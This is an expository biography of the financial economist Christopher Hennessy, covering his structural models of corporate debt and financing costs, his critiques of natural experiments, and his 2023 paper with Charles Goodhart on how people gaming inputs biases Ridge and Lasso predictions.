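# Christopher A. Hennessy: career and research in finance

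## Education and the Berkeley years: corporate debt and investment, 1992–2008

Christopher A. Hennessy is an American-trained financial economist who studies how companies raise money and how taxes and the risk of bankruptcy affect that choice. According to his London Business School staff profile, he is Professor of Finance and Chair of the Finance Faculty. He became known while at the University of California, Berkeley, for his models of corporate debt and investment, several of them written with the financial economist Toni Whited. He later studied when evidence from past policy changes can guide new ones, and in 2023 he published a paper with the British economist Charles Goodhart on what happens to machine-learning predictions when people manipulate the inputs.

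In a curriculum vitae dated July, Hennessy (2026) lists a BA in economics and political science from Swarthmore College (1992), a Master of Public Affairs from Princeton (1994) and a Princeton PhD in economics (2001), with Patrick Bolton as adviser. He was a research associate in the US Treasury's Office of Tax Analysis in 1993 and a senior consultant at the accounting firm KPMG Peat Marwick from 1994 to 1996. He joined Berkeley's Haas School of Business as an assistant professor in July 2001, held a visiting post at UCLA in 2005, and became associate professor and chair of the finance group in July 2006. He moved to London in 2008.

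Three papers from the Haas years, all in the *Journal of Finance*, won Brattle Prizes. The American Finance Association's *Dimensional Fund Advisors Prizes* page describes these as annual awards for outstanding papers on corporate finance. There are two grades, and Hennessy keeps them apart in his publication list: "distinguished" paper in 2004 and 2007, "outstanding" paper in 2005. (The awards list in the same document puts all three under "Outstanding Paper".)

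All three papers start from a structural model, which spells out what people or firms want, can do and know, so that an economist can compute their response to a new situation. Structural estimation means choosing the numbers in such a model so that its behaviour matches real data. An ordinary regression of debt on profits describes how the two have moved together, but a structural model can also be used to predict the effect of something that has never happened, such as a doubling of the cost of issuing shares, if the model is roughly right. Much later, Hennessy used the same approach with Goodhart to study the gaming of predictions.

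### Why an indebted firm turns down good projects

Suppose a project costs 100 and is worth 130. The firm already has a lot of debt and a 30% chance of failing, in which case its lenders take everything, including the project. Shareholders would put up the 100 but collect the 130 in only 70% of cases, so they expect to receive 91. They decline, although the project would have added 30 to the firm's total value. The other 39 in expected value would have gone to the lenders, who contributed nothing to the project. Economists call this problem debt overhang, and Stewart Myers gave the classic account of it in 1977.

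Hennessy (2004), in *Tobin's "Q", Debt Overhang, and Investment*, modeled the problem for a firm that keeps investing over time. Shareholders in the model underinvest because whatever the firm's capital earns after default goes to someone else. Debt therefore distorts the kind of investment as well as the amount, discouraging investment in long-lived assets such as factories more than in shorter-lived ones such as delivery vans. As a rough illustration, if a firm has a 5% chance of defaulting each year, its shareholders can expect to collect 95% of what a new asset earns in its first year, but only about 36% of what it earns in its twentieth.

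By the same reasoning, the usual measure of investment opportunities is flawed. In the standard theory, investment depends on marginal q, the value of one more unit of capital divided by its cost. Researchers can't observe marginal q, so they use average q, the market value of the whole firm divided by the cost of replacing its capital. Fumio Hayashi showed in 1982 that the two are equal under certain conditions, one of which is perfect financial markets. Risky debt breaks the equality because the firm's market value includes the value of its debt, which in turn includes what lenders expect to recover in a default. In the example above, the project has a q of 1.30 for the whole firm but 0.91 for the people deciding whether to build it, so a researcher who sees only the 1.30 will find that the firm invests less than expected.

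Hennessy tested for debt overhang by deriving an observable proxy for the value of capital to shareholders alone. If overhang matters, a firm whose lenders stand to recover more should invest less than its average q would predict. Using estimators that allow for measurement error in q, he found a statistically significant overhang effect. The effect appeared regardless of firms' ability to issue more secured debt. Such debt might let a firm avoid overhang by giving a new lender first claim on a new project, so that the old lenders could not capture its value.

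Perla, Pflueger and Szkup (2024) have since challenged the theory directly, showing that a firm with existing debt and a single investment opportunity may want to invest too much. The firm finances the project entirely with new debt, which makes it default sooner. Part of what it had promised its existing lenders then becomes claims on the bankrupt firm, and the owners can sell some of these claims to the new lenders, in effect selling the same cash flow twice. Whether an indebted firm invests too much or too little therefore depends on how freely it can borrow again and whether its existing lenders have protected themselves against that. Hennessy's regression result is evidence that underinvestment dominated among the firms he studied, but not that it must dominate everywhere.

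### A firm with no target for its debt

The overhang problem takes a firm's debt as given. The textbook explanation of how much debt a firm chooses is the trade-off theory. As Hennessy, Kasahara and Strebulaev (2021) summarise it, firms weigh the tax advantages of debt against the costs of bankruptcy and distress.

Debt has a tax advantage because companies can deduct interest from taxable profit. Hennessy and Whited (2005), in *Beyond Investment-Cash Flow Sensitivities*, a draft from March of that year, used tax rates of 40% on corporate profit, 29.6% on interest and at most 12% on payouts to shareholders. At those rates, a lender keeps 70 cents of each dollar of profit paid out as interest. If the company instead pays tax on the dollar and distributes the rest to shareholders, they may keep as little as 53 cents. In the static version of the theory, a firm borrows until the added risk of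 bankruptcy offsets the tax saving on another dollar of debt. The firm therefore has one best ratio of debt to value and should return to it after any disturbance. The theory also predicts that more profitable firms will have more debt because they have more tax to save, but Lazzati and Menichini (2015) note that the evidence points almost unanimously the other way.

In *Debt Dynamics*, Hennessy and Whited (2005) changed the problem by having the firm choose its debt, payouts and investment together each period. The firm faces a graduated corporate income tax, personal taxes on interest and payouts, costs of financial distress, and a cost of issuing shares. With these taxes and costs in the model, the value of borrowing one more dollar depends on what the firm would do with it.

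Three hypothetical firms have the same prospects and the same project, which costs 100. The first has 120 in cash. It can pay for the project itself, so any extra borrowed dollar could only go to shareholders, who would keep perhaps 88 cents of it. It therefore has little reason to borrow and may well save. The second has 70, so it borrows only the missing 30 and neither issues shares nor pays anything out. The third has 10 and may have to sell new shares, which by the draft's estimates costs about four cents for the first dollar raised. Borrowing helps it avoid that cost, so it borrows heavily and issues shares only to cover the rest.

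The cost of borrowing likewise depends on what the firm expects. It must repay next year, and each dollar of repayment costs it more if it expects to be short of cash and selling shares by then. The firm holds some savings for the same reason, since cash today can spare it a share issue later. Without that benefit, it would do better to pay the cash out, because interest on corporate savings is taxed at the corporate rate, which is higher than the rate shareholders would pay if they invested the money themselves.

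This leads to the paper's best-known result, that there is no target debt ratio. The three firms have the same prospects and all behave optimally, yet one saves while another is deep in debt, only because they have different amounts of money left from the past. A firm's debt therefore depends on its history. A firm that had plenty of cash last year carries less debt this year, and profitable firms tend to have plenty of cash, so Lazzati and Menichini count the paper among those that reconcile the trade-off theory with the low debt of profitable firms.

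Later work has supported the 2005 paper's idea that debt is a by-product of past funding needs. In *Capital Structure Dynamics and Transitory Debt*, DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Whited (2008) built a successor model in which firms borrow temporarily to meet unexpected investment opportunities, and it reproduced the long-run paths of corporate debt that other researchers had found in the data. The 2005 finding that firms have no target debt level is less secure. *Leverage Dynamics under Costly Equity Issuance* also makes share issues costly, but the firm in its model has a target and keeps its debt low because issuing shares is so expensive. Debt tends to return to the target when it is low, whereas a firm whose debt has grown too high pays the cost of issuing shares to reduce it. Costly share issues therefore don't eliminate targets by themselves, and the 2005 result must depend partly on the model's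 other assumptions.

The tax motive has held up less well, partly because of work by Whited. In *Taxes Depress Corporate Borrowing*, Ivanov, Pettit and Whited (2024) used differences in state corporate tax rates and found that small private firms take on more debt after a tax cut. The simple trade-off theory predicts the opposite, because a lower tax rate makes the interest deduction worth less. A dynamic model can explain the finding more easily, since a tax cut also raises the after-tax return on investment and firms may borrow to invest. But for these firms, the interest deduction can't be the main influence on borrowing.

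### Estimating the cost of outside money

In all of this work, the firm's behaviour depends on how much it costs to issue shares or go bankrupt. For about fifteen years, economists had tried to estimate these costs from a single number. Steven Fazzari, Glenn Hubbard and Bruce Petersen had argued in 1988 that a firm that has trouble raising money ties its investment closely to its cash flow, so the strength of that link, the investment-cash flow sensitivity, should measure how much trouble it has. Steven Kaplan and Luigi Zingales disputed this on theoretical grounds in 1997. In their March 2005 draft, Hennessy and Whited raised what seems to be the decisive objection, that one regression coefficient is not enough to recover several different costs (taxes, bankruptcy, and the fixed and variable costs of new shares).

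Hennessy and Whited (2007), in *How Costly Is External Financing*, the published successor to that draft, estimated the costs by the simulated method of moments. A moment here is just a summary statistic, such as an average, a variance or a regression slope. The core model barely changed between the two versions, and the draft sets out the procedure in detail:

1. Write down the firm's problem. Each year it chooses capital *k* and debt *b* to maximise the value of its shares. Operating profit is *z·k^α*, where *α* is below 1, so each extra machine earns less than the last, and *z* is a random level of business conditions that persists from year to year. Raising an amount *x* by selling shares costs λ₀ + λ₁*x* + λ₂*x*². A default destroys a fraction ξ of the firm's capital.
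2. Guess the unknown parameters and solve the model by computer. The interest rate depends on the risk of default and the risk of default depends on the interest rate, so the program begins by supposing that lenders charge the riskless rate. It finds the situations in which shareholders would walk away, reprices the debt, and repeats until nothing changes.
3. Simulate 10,000 artificial firms for 50 years and keep the last nine, by which time the arbitrary starting point has stopped mattering. Do this six times over.
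4. Compute the same moments from the artificial firms and from real ones.
5. Measure the gap as (*M* − *m*(θ))′*W*(*M* − *m*(θ)), where *M* holds the real moments, *m*(θ) holds the simulated ones at the guessed parameters θ, and *W* gives more weight to moments that the data pin down precisely. Then change the guess, and go on until the gap is as small as possible.

For the draft, the real firms came from Compustat, a database of company accounts. The sample ran from 1993 to 2001, left out financial and regulated firms, and had between 592 and 1,128 observations a year. Hennessy and Whited matched twelve moments to estimate eight parameters. Eight of the moments describe financing:

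- the average, variance and skewness of share issues relative to assets;
- how often firms issue shares, how often they neither issue nor pay out, and how often they save rather than borrow;
- the variance of payouts and the average ratio of net debt to assets.

The other four are the responses of investment to q and to cash flow, and the persistence and volatility of income.

They chose these because the theory predicts what each one should reveal. A large fixed cost λ₀ makes share issues rare and lumpy. A large λ₁ leads many firms to neither issue shares nor pay out, and a large λ₂ discourages very big issues. If bankruptcy is expensive, firms keep their debt low and hold cash more often.

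The model fit the data fairly well, with some misses. Average net debt was 7.8% of assets in the simulation and 7.5% in the data. But the simulated firms issued shares in 15.6% of years, compared with 9.9% for real firms, and their investment responded to cash flow only a little over half as strongly as real firms' investment did. A formal test of whether the model could have produced all twelve moments did not reject it (p = 0.36).

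These are the estimates from the draft and from the journal version:

| Estimate | Cost of the first dollar of new shares | Bankruptcy cost, share of capital |
|---|---|---|
| Hennessy and Whited, March 2005 draft, all firms | 3.9% | 12.2% |
| Hennessy and Whited, 2007, all firms | 8.3% | 10.4% |
| 2007, large firms | 5.0% | 8.4% |
| 2007, small firms | 10.7% | 15.1% |

According to the published figures, a large firm loses five cents on the first dollar of shares it sells and a small firm almost eleven, and the cost per dollar rises with the size of the issue. The estimates are meant to cover more than fees. Investors may take a share issue as a sign that insiders think the shares are overpriced, and a bankrupt firm may lose customers as well as paying lawyers. These indirect costs are not billed, but they should affect what firms do, so the method infers them from firms' behavior. As a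 check, the draft compares its estimated average variable cost of 5.8% for share issues with the 4.4% found in a study of underwriters' fees. The difference is a plausible amount for the cost of investors' suspicion.

Between the draft and the journal version, Hennessy and Whited changed the sample, the list of moments and the set of parameters they estimated. Their estimate of the share-issue cost for all firms rose from 3.9% to 8.3%, a change of more than two of the draft's standard errors, which were 1.8 percentage points each. The bankruptcy cost estimate changed less, but the draft's figure was very imprecise, with a standard error of 37 percentage points, and they could not rule out a cost of zero.

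Hennessy and Whited then returned to the old debate over financing constraints, using their estimated model to raise firms' cost of finance, an experiment nobody can run on real firms. Many common proxies for financing constraints fell when the costs rose. The draft explains this result for the sensitivity of investment to cash flow. High cash flow partly reflects good business conditions, and so good opportunities to invest. A firm that can sell shares cheaply responds to good news by investing a lot. If selling shares is expensive, it responds less, and the measured link between cash flow and investment weakens. Higher bankruptcy costs strengthen the link, because firms then borrow less and hold more cash, which leaves them free to act on good news.

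Hennessy and Whited also sorted their simulated firms into three classes by payout, as Fazzari and his colleagues had done with real firms. The cash flow coefficients were 0.134 for the lowest payers, 0.039 for the middle class and 0.108 for the highest. All the simulated firms faced identical financing costs, so these differences did not measure financial constraint. The published paper does support some proxies for constraint, since its estimated financing costs are higher for low-dividend firms and for firms that two existing indexes, the Cleary and Whited-Wu indexes, identify as constrained.

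The main objection to all these numbers is that they depend on the assumed model. If managers avoid debt because they dislike being monitored by lenders, the model has no parameter for that. The search will instead fit the low debt by raising ξ, which will make bankruptcy look expensive. Passing the statistical test only partly answers this objection, since a quite different model might pass it too.

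Economists have since compared rival models of financing on several samples of firms. They judged each model by how well it reproduced firms' decision rules (how investment and financing vary with a firm's circumstances), so the results depend less on a hand-picked list of averages. Trade-off models, which include Hennessy and Whited's, did best for the larger Compustat firms. A limited-commitment model, in which lenders restrict credit because the borrower could walk away from the debt, did better for smaller firms. A moral-hazard model, in which insiders can hide what they do with the money, did better for private firms. On that evidence, the large-firm estimates of 5.0% and 8.4% are more reliable than the small-firm estimates of 10.7% and 15.1%, which may partly reflect limits on credit that the 2007 model leaves out.

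## London Business School and the limits of natural experiments, 2008–2022

Hennessy took up his London professorship in July 2008. According to London Business School's profile, he was one of four Rising Stars in Financial Economics in 2010. The profile also lists him as the current editor of the *Review of Corporate Finance Studies*, but the CV on the school's website dates that post to 2011–2014. From 2011 to 2015 he held a European Research Council grant to study how tax changes affect corporate financing.

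Hennessy also worked with Gilles Chemla of Imperial College London on security design, or what kinds of claims a firm should sell to investors. Their "Skin-in-the-Game and Moral Hazard" (2014) concerns lenders that sell on the loans they make and so have less reason to check their borrowers. A lender that keeps a share of the loans, its "skin in the game", has more reason to be careful, but it may choose to keep a different share from the one a regulator would want.

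The research grant mostly funded a critique of natural experiments. A natural experiment is an event outside the researcher's control, such as a tax change, that affects some firms or people as if at random. If one state raises its corporate tax and a similar state does not, an economist can compare how firms' debt changed in each and attribute the difference to the tax. In his Nobel lecture, *Empirical Strategies in Economics*, Angrist (2022) explained that randomness makes the two groups comparable to begin with, so any later difference in their average outcomes reflects only the treatment.

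In his project description on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, Hennessy objected that the usual tests treat every tax change as a surprise that firms then believe will last forever, "until the next surprise". His objection draws on the Lucas critique, Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that relationships in past data can change when policy changes, because people adjust to the new policy. The classic example is the link between high inflation and low unemployment, which weakened once governments tried to exploit it and people came to expect the inflation. Hennessy applied Lucas's reasoning about large models of the whole economy to the random shocks that many economists had turned to because they distrusted models.

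Hennessy set out his general position in *Model Before Measurement*, an invited essay published in July 2013. It was partly a reply to Ivo Welch's *A Critique of Recent Quantitative and Deep-Structure Modeling in Capital Structure Research* (2013), which used Hennessy and Whited's 2005 debt model as one of its two examples. Welch complained that the evidence for such models was so indirect that unrelated forces could have produced it, and that nobody had tested the models in quasi-experimental settings. Hennessy answered that ordinary tests have a modeling problem too. Researchers often derive a regression from a theory by verbal argument, or from a static model that makes no prediction about the quantities in the data, such as investment rates. They can then reject a true theory because they were wrong about what it predicted, a problem Hennessy calls "false falsification".

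Welch asked for quasi-experimental tests, which first require working out what a structural model predicts for a quasi-experiment. Hennessy did this with Ilya Strebulaev of Stanford.

### When the response to a random shock is misleading

*Beyond Random Assignment* (Hennessy and Strebulaev, 2020; online November 2019) compares the causal effect as theory defines it with the jump in investment that an economist observes when a policy changes. The theoretical effect is the difference in investment between a world where one policy has always been in place and always will be, and a world with a different permanent policy.

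A made-up example shows how much they can differ. A machine never wears out and earns 10 a year after tax when taxes are low and 9 when they are high. The interest rate is 5%, and investment is proportional to the discounted value of a machine's profits. If each tax regime lasted forever, the machine would be worth 10/0.05 = 200 under low taxes and 9/0.05 = 180 under high taxes, a gap of 20.

Suppose the government switches between the two regimes at random, with an intensity of 10% a year in either direction, and firms know it. Let *D* be the difference in the machine's value between the low-tax and high-tax regimes. The machine earns 1 more each year under low taxes, but it loses *D* in value if low taxes end and gains *D* if high taxes end. So 0.05*D* = 1 − 0.10*D* − 0.10*D*, which gives *D* = 1/(0.05 + 0.20) = 4. The machine is worth 192 under low taxes and 188 under high ones. An economist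 who measures investment just before and just after a switch will therefore find one fifth of the effect of a permanent change, even though the switch was random and the data are perfect.

*Beyond Random Assignment*, an October 2015 working paper by Hennessy and Strebulaev, gives the general formula for two regimes. The response equals the causal effect multiplied by ρ/(ρ + λ₁ + λ₂), where λ₁ and λ₂ are the switching intensities and ρ is the interest rate plus depreciation minus expected growth. Even if each regime lasts ten years on average, the response is less than half the causal effect whenever ρ is below 20%.

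With more than two possible policies, the response can also have the wrong sign. In one of the paper's examples, firms await a permanent rise in profitability that is equally likely to be any size from 0 to 1. They expect to wait five years, and ρ is 5%. The average rise is 0.5, so, allowing for the wait, firms invest in advance as much as they would for a certain, immediate rise of 0.5/1.25 = 0.40. If the actual rise is 0.3, profits go up but investment falls, because firms had already invested for a rise of 0.40. An economist who took this experiment at face value would conclude that higher profits discourage investment. The response has the wrong sign for the 40% of possible outcomes below 0.40, and in the other 60% it has the right sign but is too small.

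The response can also be too large. If the change could be anything from −0.20 to 0.80, this happens in 20% of cases, because firms that expected a rise react strongly to a cut. The response has the wrong sign in 24% of cases and is too small in the remaining 56%. The bias comes from the expected change, so it matters least when the actual change is much bigger, which makes large reforms better experiments than small ones.

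The response equals the causal effect when the policy variable is a martingale, meaning that its expected future value always equals its present value. Possible rises and falls then cancel out, and firms invest as if today's policy will last forever, although they know it may not. This condition is hard to meet. A tax rate at its maximum can only stay there or fall, so a rate that moves between a floor and a ceiling is a martingale only if it stops permanently when it reaches either one. Neither regime in the machine example meets the condition.

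Hennessy and Strebulaev applied their method to the setting of Michael Greenstone's 2001 study of the US Clean Air Act, which puts tighter rules on polluting firms in counties that miss air-quality targets. A county can pass or fail on each of four pollutants, so there are 16 possible states and 240 possible changes between them. They estimated the chance of each change from Greenstone's published statistics and assumed a profit loss for each failure. The response was usually too small. It was too large for 24 of the changes and had the wrong sign for only 8, mainly because counties tend to move one step at a time and big changes are seldom expected. So in this case the critique matters little for testing whether regulation reduces investment, but more for estimating the size of the loss.

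An economist who knows the switching intensities can use the same mathematics to correct the error, by computing how much each policy change altered the value of capital and rescaling the response. In the machine example, this means multiplying by five. Without such a correction, a response from one economy is a poor guide to another where policy changes more or less often, as Lucas would have expected, and sometimes even to the next change in the same economy. Hennessy and Strebulaev simulated an economy with ten evenly spaced policy levels and polarized politics, which tends to move policy toward the extremes. The largest response to a single step was almost five times the smallest.

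### Tax experiments that miss the tax effect

Hennessy, Kasahara and Strebulaev brought the argument back to corporate debt in *Empirical Analysis of Corporate Tax Reforms* (2018), a draft of a paper later published in the *Journal of Financial Economics*. They simulated firms that borrow only because interest is tax-deductible, then raised the tax rate from 36% to 40% for some of them and kept a perfect control group. The firms expected each tax regime to last ten years.

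A comparison of two worlds with constant tax rates implies that the higher rate raises the ratio of debt to firm value by 1.41 percentage points. The average estimate from the simulated experiments was 0.45 points, and about 45% of the experiments showed no statistically significant effect. Issuing debt is expensive, so only some firms react quickly, and those that do borrow less than they would if they thought the new rate was permanent. Random differences in the firms' fortunes then make the remaining effect harder to detect.

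The simulated firms also responded more to tax increases than to tax cuts, by about a third when the change was 15 percentage points. An increase makes it worth paying the fees to issue more debt, while a cut mostly gives firms a reason to leave their debt unchanged. Florian Heider and Alexander Ljungqvist found some evidence of this asymmetry in 2015, when they showed that US firms borrowed more after state tax increases and did not respond to cuts. But responses in this two-rate model can only be too small, so it can't explain the finding by Ivanov, Pettit and Whited that small private firms borrow more after a tax cut.

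A weak response isn't evidence that the tax is harmless, either. When Hennessy and colleagues made bankruptcy more expensive in the simulation, firms became more cautious about borrowing and the measured tax effect shrank, but the economic loss from tax-driven bankruptcies grew.

### When the government will act on the results

These problems arise even if nobody uses the evidence. In *Rational expectations and the paradox of policy-relevant natural experiments*, Chemla and Hennessy (2020) argued that if the government does use it, firms take the government's likely decision into account during the experiment, which changes the result.

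In the full working paper, *The Paradox of Policy-Relevant RCTs and Natural Experiments*, Chemla and Hennessy (2016) give an example involving a pollution cap. Two industries each gain between 0 and 1 from a looser cap, with every value equally likely. Firms know their own industry's gain, but the government does not. It loosens everyone's cap for an average of 6.7 years, infers each industry's gain from how much investment rises, and then sets a permanent policy. This government cares about the environment and will keep the looser cap only if the average gain is below 0.60, since a high gain would bring a lot of investment in polluting capital.

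When an industry's true gain is 1, the average will stay below 0.60 only if the other industry's gain is under 0.20. A firm in the first industry therefore puts the chance of keeping the looser cap at one in five. At the paper's discount rates, half the value of a permanent loosening comes during the experiment and half afterwards, so the firm counts on 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 of the full value and invests accordingly. An economist who assumes that firms expect the change to last will estimate the first industry's gain at 0.60 instead of 1.

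This error would disappear if the government couldn't change the policy afterwards or thought the evidence too poor to use, which is the paradox in the title. To interpret the results correctly, an economist must know what the government is trying to achieve and what firms believed about the gains beforehand, and random assignment provides neither. In some cases even that knowledge isn't enough, because the same measured response can fit more than one true gain. Firms that would gain a great deal may hardly respond, because they expect the government to tighten the cap when gains are large.

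Chemla and Hennessy distinguish this problem from the Lucas critique, which is about how behavior will change under a future policy. In their model, the expected future policy alters what the economist measures today. The problem also resembles Goodhart's law, Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once it is used for control. But no firm in the model is trying to mislead anyone. Each plans for the policy it expects and is too small to affect the results.

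It is less clear how often this matters in practice. It matters only if firms know that an experiment is under way, expect the government to learn from it, and are making decisions with long-lasting consequences. Chemla and Hennessy claim that the problem will grow as governments tie policy more closely to this kind of evidence, but not that it is universal.

### The case for natural experiments

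Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke gave the best-known defense of the method in 2010, when they described the spread of natural experiments and randomized trials as a "credibility revolution". Older studies often compared firms or people who had chosen their own treatment, so the results depended on disputable assumptions about why they chose it. Random assignment removes the need for those assumptions. Angrist and Pischke also wrote in their textbook, in a passage that Chemla and Hennessy quote, that most common estimators have a simple interpretation "that is not heavily model dependent".

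Hennessy doesn't dispute the first claim, and his simulated experiments are all random by construction. He disputes the second. The defenders have a good reply to part of his objection, because a natural experiment correctly measures the effect of the change that took place. In the machine example, 4 is the right answer for a government that wants to know what its last switch did, or what the next one will do. It is wrong only as an estimate of a permanent reform's effect or as a test of a theory about permanent differences.

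A randomized control group also partly resolves the paradox. Treated and untreated firms have the same expectations about what the government will do after the trial, so those expectations can cancel out when an economist compares the groups. Chemla and Hennessy show that they cancel exactly if investing has no fixed cost, capital can be resold at its purchase price, and adjustment costs rise with the square of investment. Otherwise some error remains. In one of their simulated trials, which violates the last condition, a true gain of 1 is measured as 0.70.

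Angrist and Pischke accepted that any one estimate is local to its time and place, and proposed collecting more estimates. This does less to answer Hennessy's argument, because where tax changes are frequent, firms have learned to regard each one as temporary. Hennessy and Strebulaev cite studies that used 13 changes in US corporate income tax and 54 tax shocks since the Second World War. More changes make an estimate more precise but can move it further from the effect of a permanent reform.

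In later work, Hennessy argued that randomization can remove part of what a manager needs to know. Chemla and Hennessy's July 2020 paper, *Signaling, Random Assignment, and Causal Effect Estimation*, starts from the fact that investors learn from a company's choices. Investors may infer from a company's decision to borrow heavily that its managers are confident about future profits, but they can infer nothing from debt assigned by lottery. An estimate from random assignment would therefore leave out the market's reaction to the decision, which a finance chief would want to include.

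The weakness of Hennessy's alternative is that its corrections depend on what firms believed, which economists rarely observe. If firms in the machine example thought the switching intensity was 5% a year instead of 10%, the correct multiplier for the response would be three instead of five. History offers some guide to how often taxes change, but firms may have had good reason to expect a particular reform to last longer than earlier ones. A researcher who reports the uncorrected response doesn't have to guess what firms believed, but readers may mistake that response for the effect of a permanent change.

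## The paper with Charles Goodhart on machine learning, 2021–2023

Charles Goodhart, a monetary economist born in 1936, studied at Cambridge and Harvard and taught briefly at the London School of Economics (LSE). He joined the Bank of England in 1968 on a two-year secondment but stayed until 1985, then returned to LSE. From 1997 to 2000 he sat on the committee that sets British interest rates.

Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, a memoir, traced his law to a relationship he had helped to estimate. In 1970 he and his colleagues at the Bank found that the amount of money people wanted to hold depended in a fairly stable way on incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this finding to argue that it could end direct limits on bank lending and control the growth of money through interest rates instead. The policy changed in 1971, and by 1972–73 broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits,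 was growing far faster than the relationship implied. Goodhart blamed the reform for much of this, because it had encouraged banks to compete for deposits by paying much better interest. He also noticed similar failures in most developed countries, almost always worst in the measure of money that the central bank had chosen to watch.

In a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The Reserve Bank of Australia, which held the conference, lists the paper as the first reference to Goodhart's law. Goodhart called the remark a "jocular footnote" and found it slightly odd that his public reputation rested on it. The more familiar version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, seems to come from Marilyn Strathern in 1997, according to Central Banking's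 *Lifetime achievement* profile of Goodhart.

*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* appeared as a working paper on the Social Science Research Network in 2021. The *International Economic Review* received the manuscript in September 2021 and a revision in July 2022, and published the twelve-page article in 2023. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) thank colleagues at London Business School and LSE for their suggestions. Little else about the collaboration is on record, and neither author appears to have published an account of how it began.

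### An answer to the Lucas critique

The paper extends Hennessy's earlier argument to machine learning. Lenders and insurers increasingly use machine learning to decide who gets credit or coverage, and a prediction model fitted to past data is open to the Lucas critique as soon as people start to respond to it. Hennessy and Goodhart drew on the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, who in 2021 named three challenges for machine learning: its need for data, the difficulty of getting people to tell the truth, and the Lucas critique. He proposed a structural model to address the last of these. Hennessy and Goodhart say that their article "provides an illustration of how this prescription can be made operational in ML".

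Hennessy and Goodhart work out how people will misreport and adjust the model to correct for it, rather than trying to make people tell the truth.

In *Andrea Enria and Pedro Duarte Neves in conversation with Charles Goodhart* (2025), Goodhart argued that his law is slightly wider than the Lucas critique because the authorities who set a target also change their behavior to make it appear that they have succeeded. The 2023 paper does not model this behavior. Its statistician wants only accurate predictions and has no reason to make the results look better than they are.

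### How people game a published model

The model has two groups of people. For the first, a statistician has honest data on everyone's covariates, which are the measured inputs to a prediction, such as income or existing debt. The statistician also knows the outcome, such as how much of a loan each person repaid, and fits a linear model to these data and publishes it.

The second group can read the model before it scores them. Each person can change any covariate at a cost, and wants the highest predicted outcome net of that cost. Such a change is manipulation because it raises the predicted outcome without changing the actual one. The statistician sees only the manipulated covariates. The paper assumes that the statistician knows the costs of manipulation and that they are the same for everyone. Both assumptions are strong. In related work by Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik, differences between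 people make it impossible to remove the error completely.

Hennessy and Goodhart study statisticians who use penalized regression. Ordinary least squares chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors in the training data. With many covariates, it tends to fit random noise in those data and then predicts badly for new people. Penalized regression adds a penalty for large slopes to the sum of squared errors. The penalty is λΣβⱼ² in Ridge and λΣ|βⱼ| in Lasso, where βⱼ is the slope on covariate *j* and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For each λ there is a limit *t* such that minimising the sum of squared errors while keeping Σβⱼ² (for Ridge) or Σ|βⱼ| (for Lasso) at or below *t* gives the same slopes. Lasso often sets slopes to exactly zero, which drops those covariates from the model, but Ridge almost never does.

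Suppose that changing a covariate by an amount *a* costs *ca*²/2, so the first small change is nearly free and each further one costs more. A person facing a slope of β gains β*a* in predicted outcome. She chooses *a* to maximise

β*a* − *ca*²/2,

which gives *a* = β/*c*. She manipulates more when the slope is steep and less when manipulation is expensive. Her predicted outcome rises by β × β/*c* = β²/*c*, and she pays (*c*/2)(β/*c*)² = β²/(2*c*), exactly half of what she gains. Adding up over all the covariates, a statistician who keeps using the original model will overpredict everyone's outcome by Σβⱼ²/*c*, and each person will spend Σβⱼ²/(2*c*). The overprediction is the Goodhart bias, the error that comes from applying a model fitted on honest data to manipulated data.

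For example, if the slope is 0.6 on income and −0.8 on existing debt, and *c* = 2, each applicant overstates income by 0.3 and understates debt by 0.4. The first lie adds 0.18 to the score and the second adds 0.32, so the bias is 0.5. Each applicant spends 0.25.

Statisticians commonly test a model by cross-validation, in which they fit it on part of the data and see how well it predicts the rest. Hennessy and Goodhart warned in the abstract of their 2021 working paper that cross-validation fails to detect Goodhart bias. It fails because the people in the held-out data were honest, like those in the data used to fit the model.

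Ridge limits the sum of squared slopes, which also appears in the bias formula. If the Ridge budget is *t* and all covariates are equally costly to manipulate, the bias is *t*/*c*. A statistician who tightens the budget to avoid overfitting therefore also reduces the bias, perhaps without knowing it.

The amount of manipulation, β/*c*, doesn't depend on a person's true covariates, so everyone's score rises by the same 0.5. The statistician can therefore publish the model with the same slopes and an intercept that is lower by 0.5. People will manipulate as before, because their gain from each extra unit depends only on the slopes, but every prediction will equal the one the original model would have given on true data. Hennessy and Goodhart call such a model manipulation-proof, although the manipulation continues and only its effect on the predictions disappears. This remedy is better than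 tightening the Ridge budget, which would reduce the bias without removing it and would also change how much weight the model puts on income and debt.

Raising everyone's score equally does not change the rankings, so a lender who funds the 200 highest-scoring applicants would choose the same people with or without the correction. The bias does harm when the level of the prediction matters, for instance if the lender accepts everyone above a fixed score or sets interest rates according to predicted losses.

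### The Lasso case

Lasso's penalty appears when manipulation costs are extremely steep. The paper's general cost function is (*c*/γ)|*a*|^γ, which is quadratic when γ = 2. With *c* = 1 and γ = 20, the cost is practically zero for a change of half a unit, 0.05 for one unit, and more than 52,000 for two units. So everyone changes a covariate by about one unit, whether its slope is 0.6 or −0.8. In the limit as γ goes to infinity, each person shifts every covariate the model uses by exactly one unit in the favorable direction, and the bias becomes Σ|βⱼ|, the sum that Lasso penalizes. In the example, the bias would be 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4.

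The cost of manipulation meanwhile shrinks toward zero, because people manipulate up to the point where it becomes expensive and then stop. Yet the prediction errors are larger than in the quadratic case.

In the working paper's abstract, Hennessy and Goodhart described these results as "micro-founding" Ridge and Lasso, meaning that they derived the two penalties from how people behave. In the published article's abstract, they claimed only that the bias is proportional to the penalization, which seems the fairer description. The formulas show that the penalties happen to limit the right quantities, but a statistician who can correct the intercept doesn't need a penalty for this purpose.

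### When costs depend on percentages

A fixed cost per unit is implausible for company accounts. Adding a million to reported sales is much easier for a firm that sells a billion than for one that sells two million. Hennessy and Goodhart therefore also consider costs that depend on the percentage change. In the quadratic case, changing a true value *x* by *a* costs (*c*/2)(*a*/*x*)²*x*, where *x* is positive. The best choice is now *a* = β*x*/*c*, so everyone changes the covariate by the same percentage instead of the same amount.

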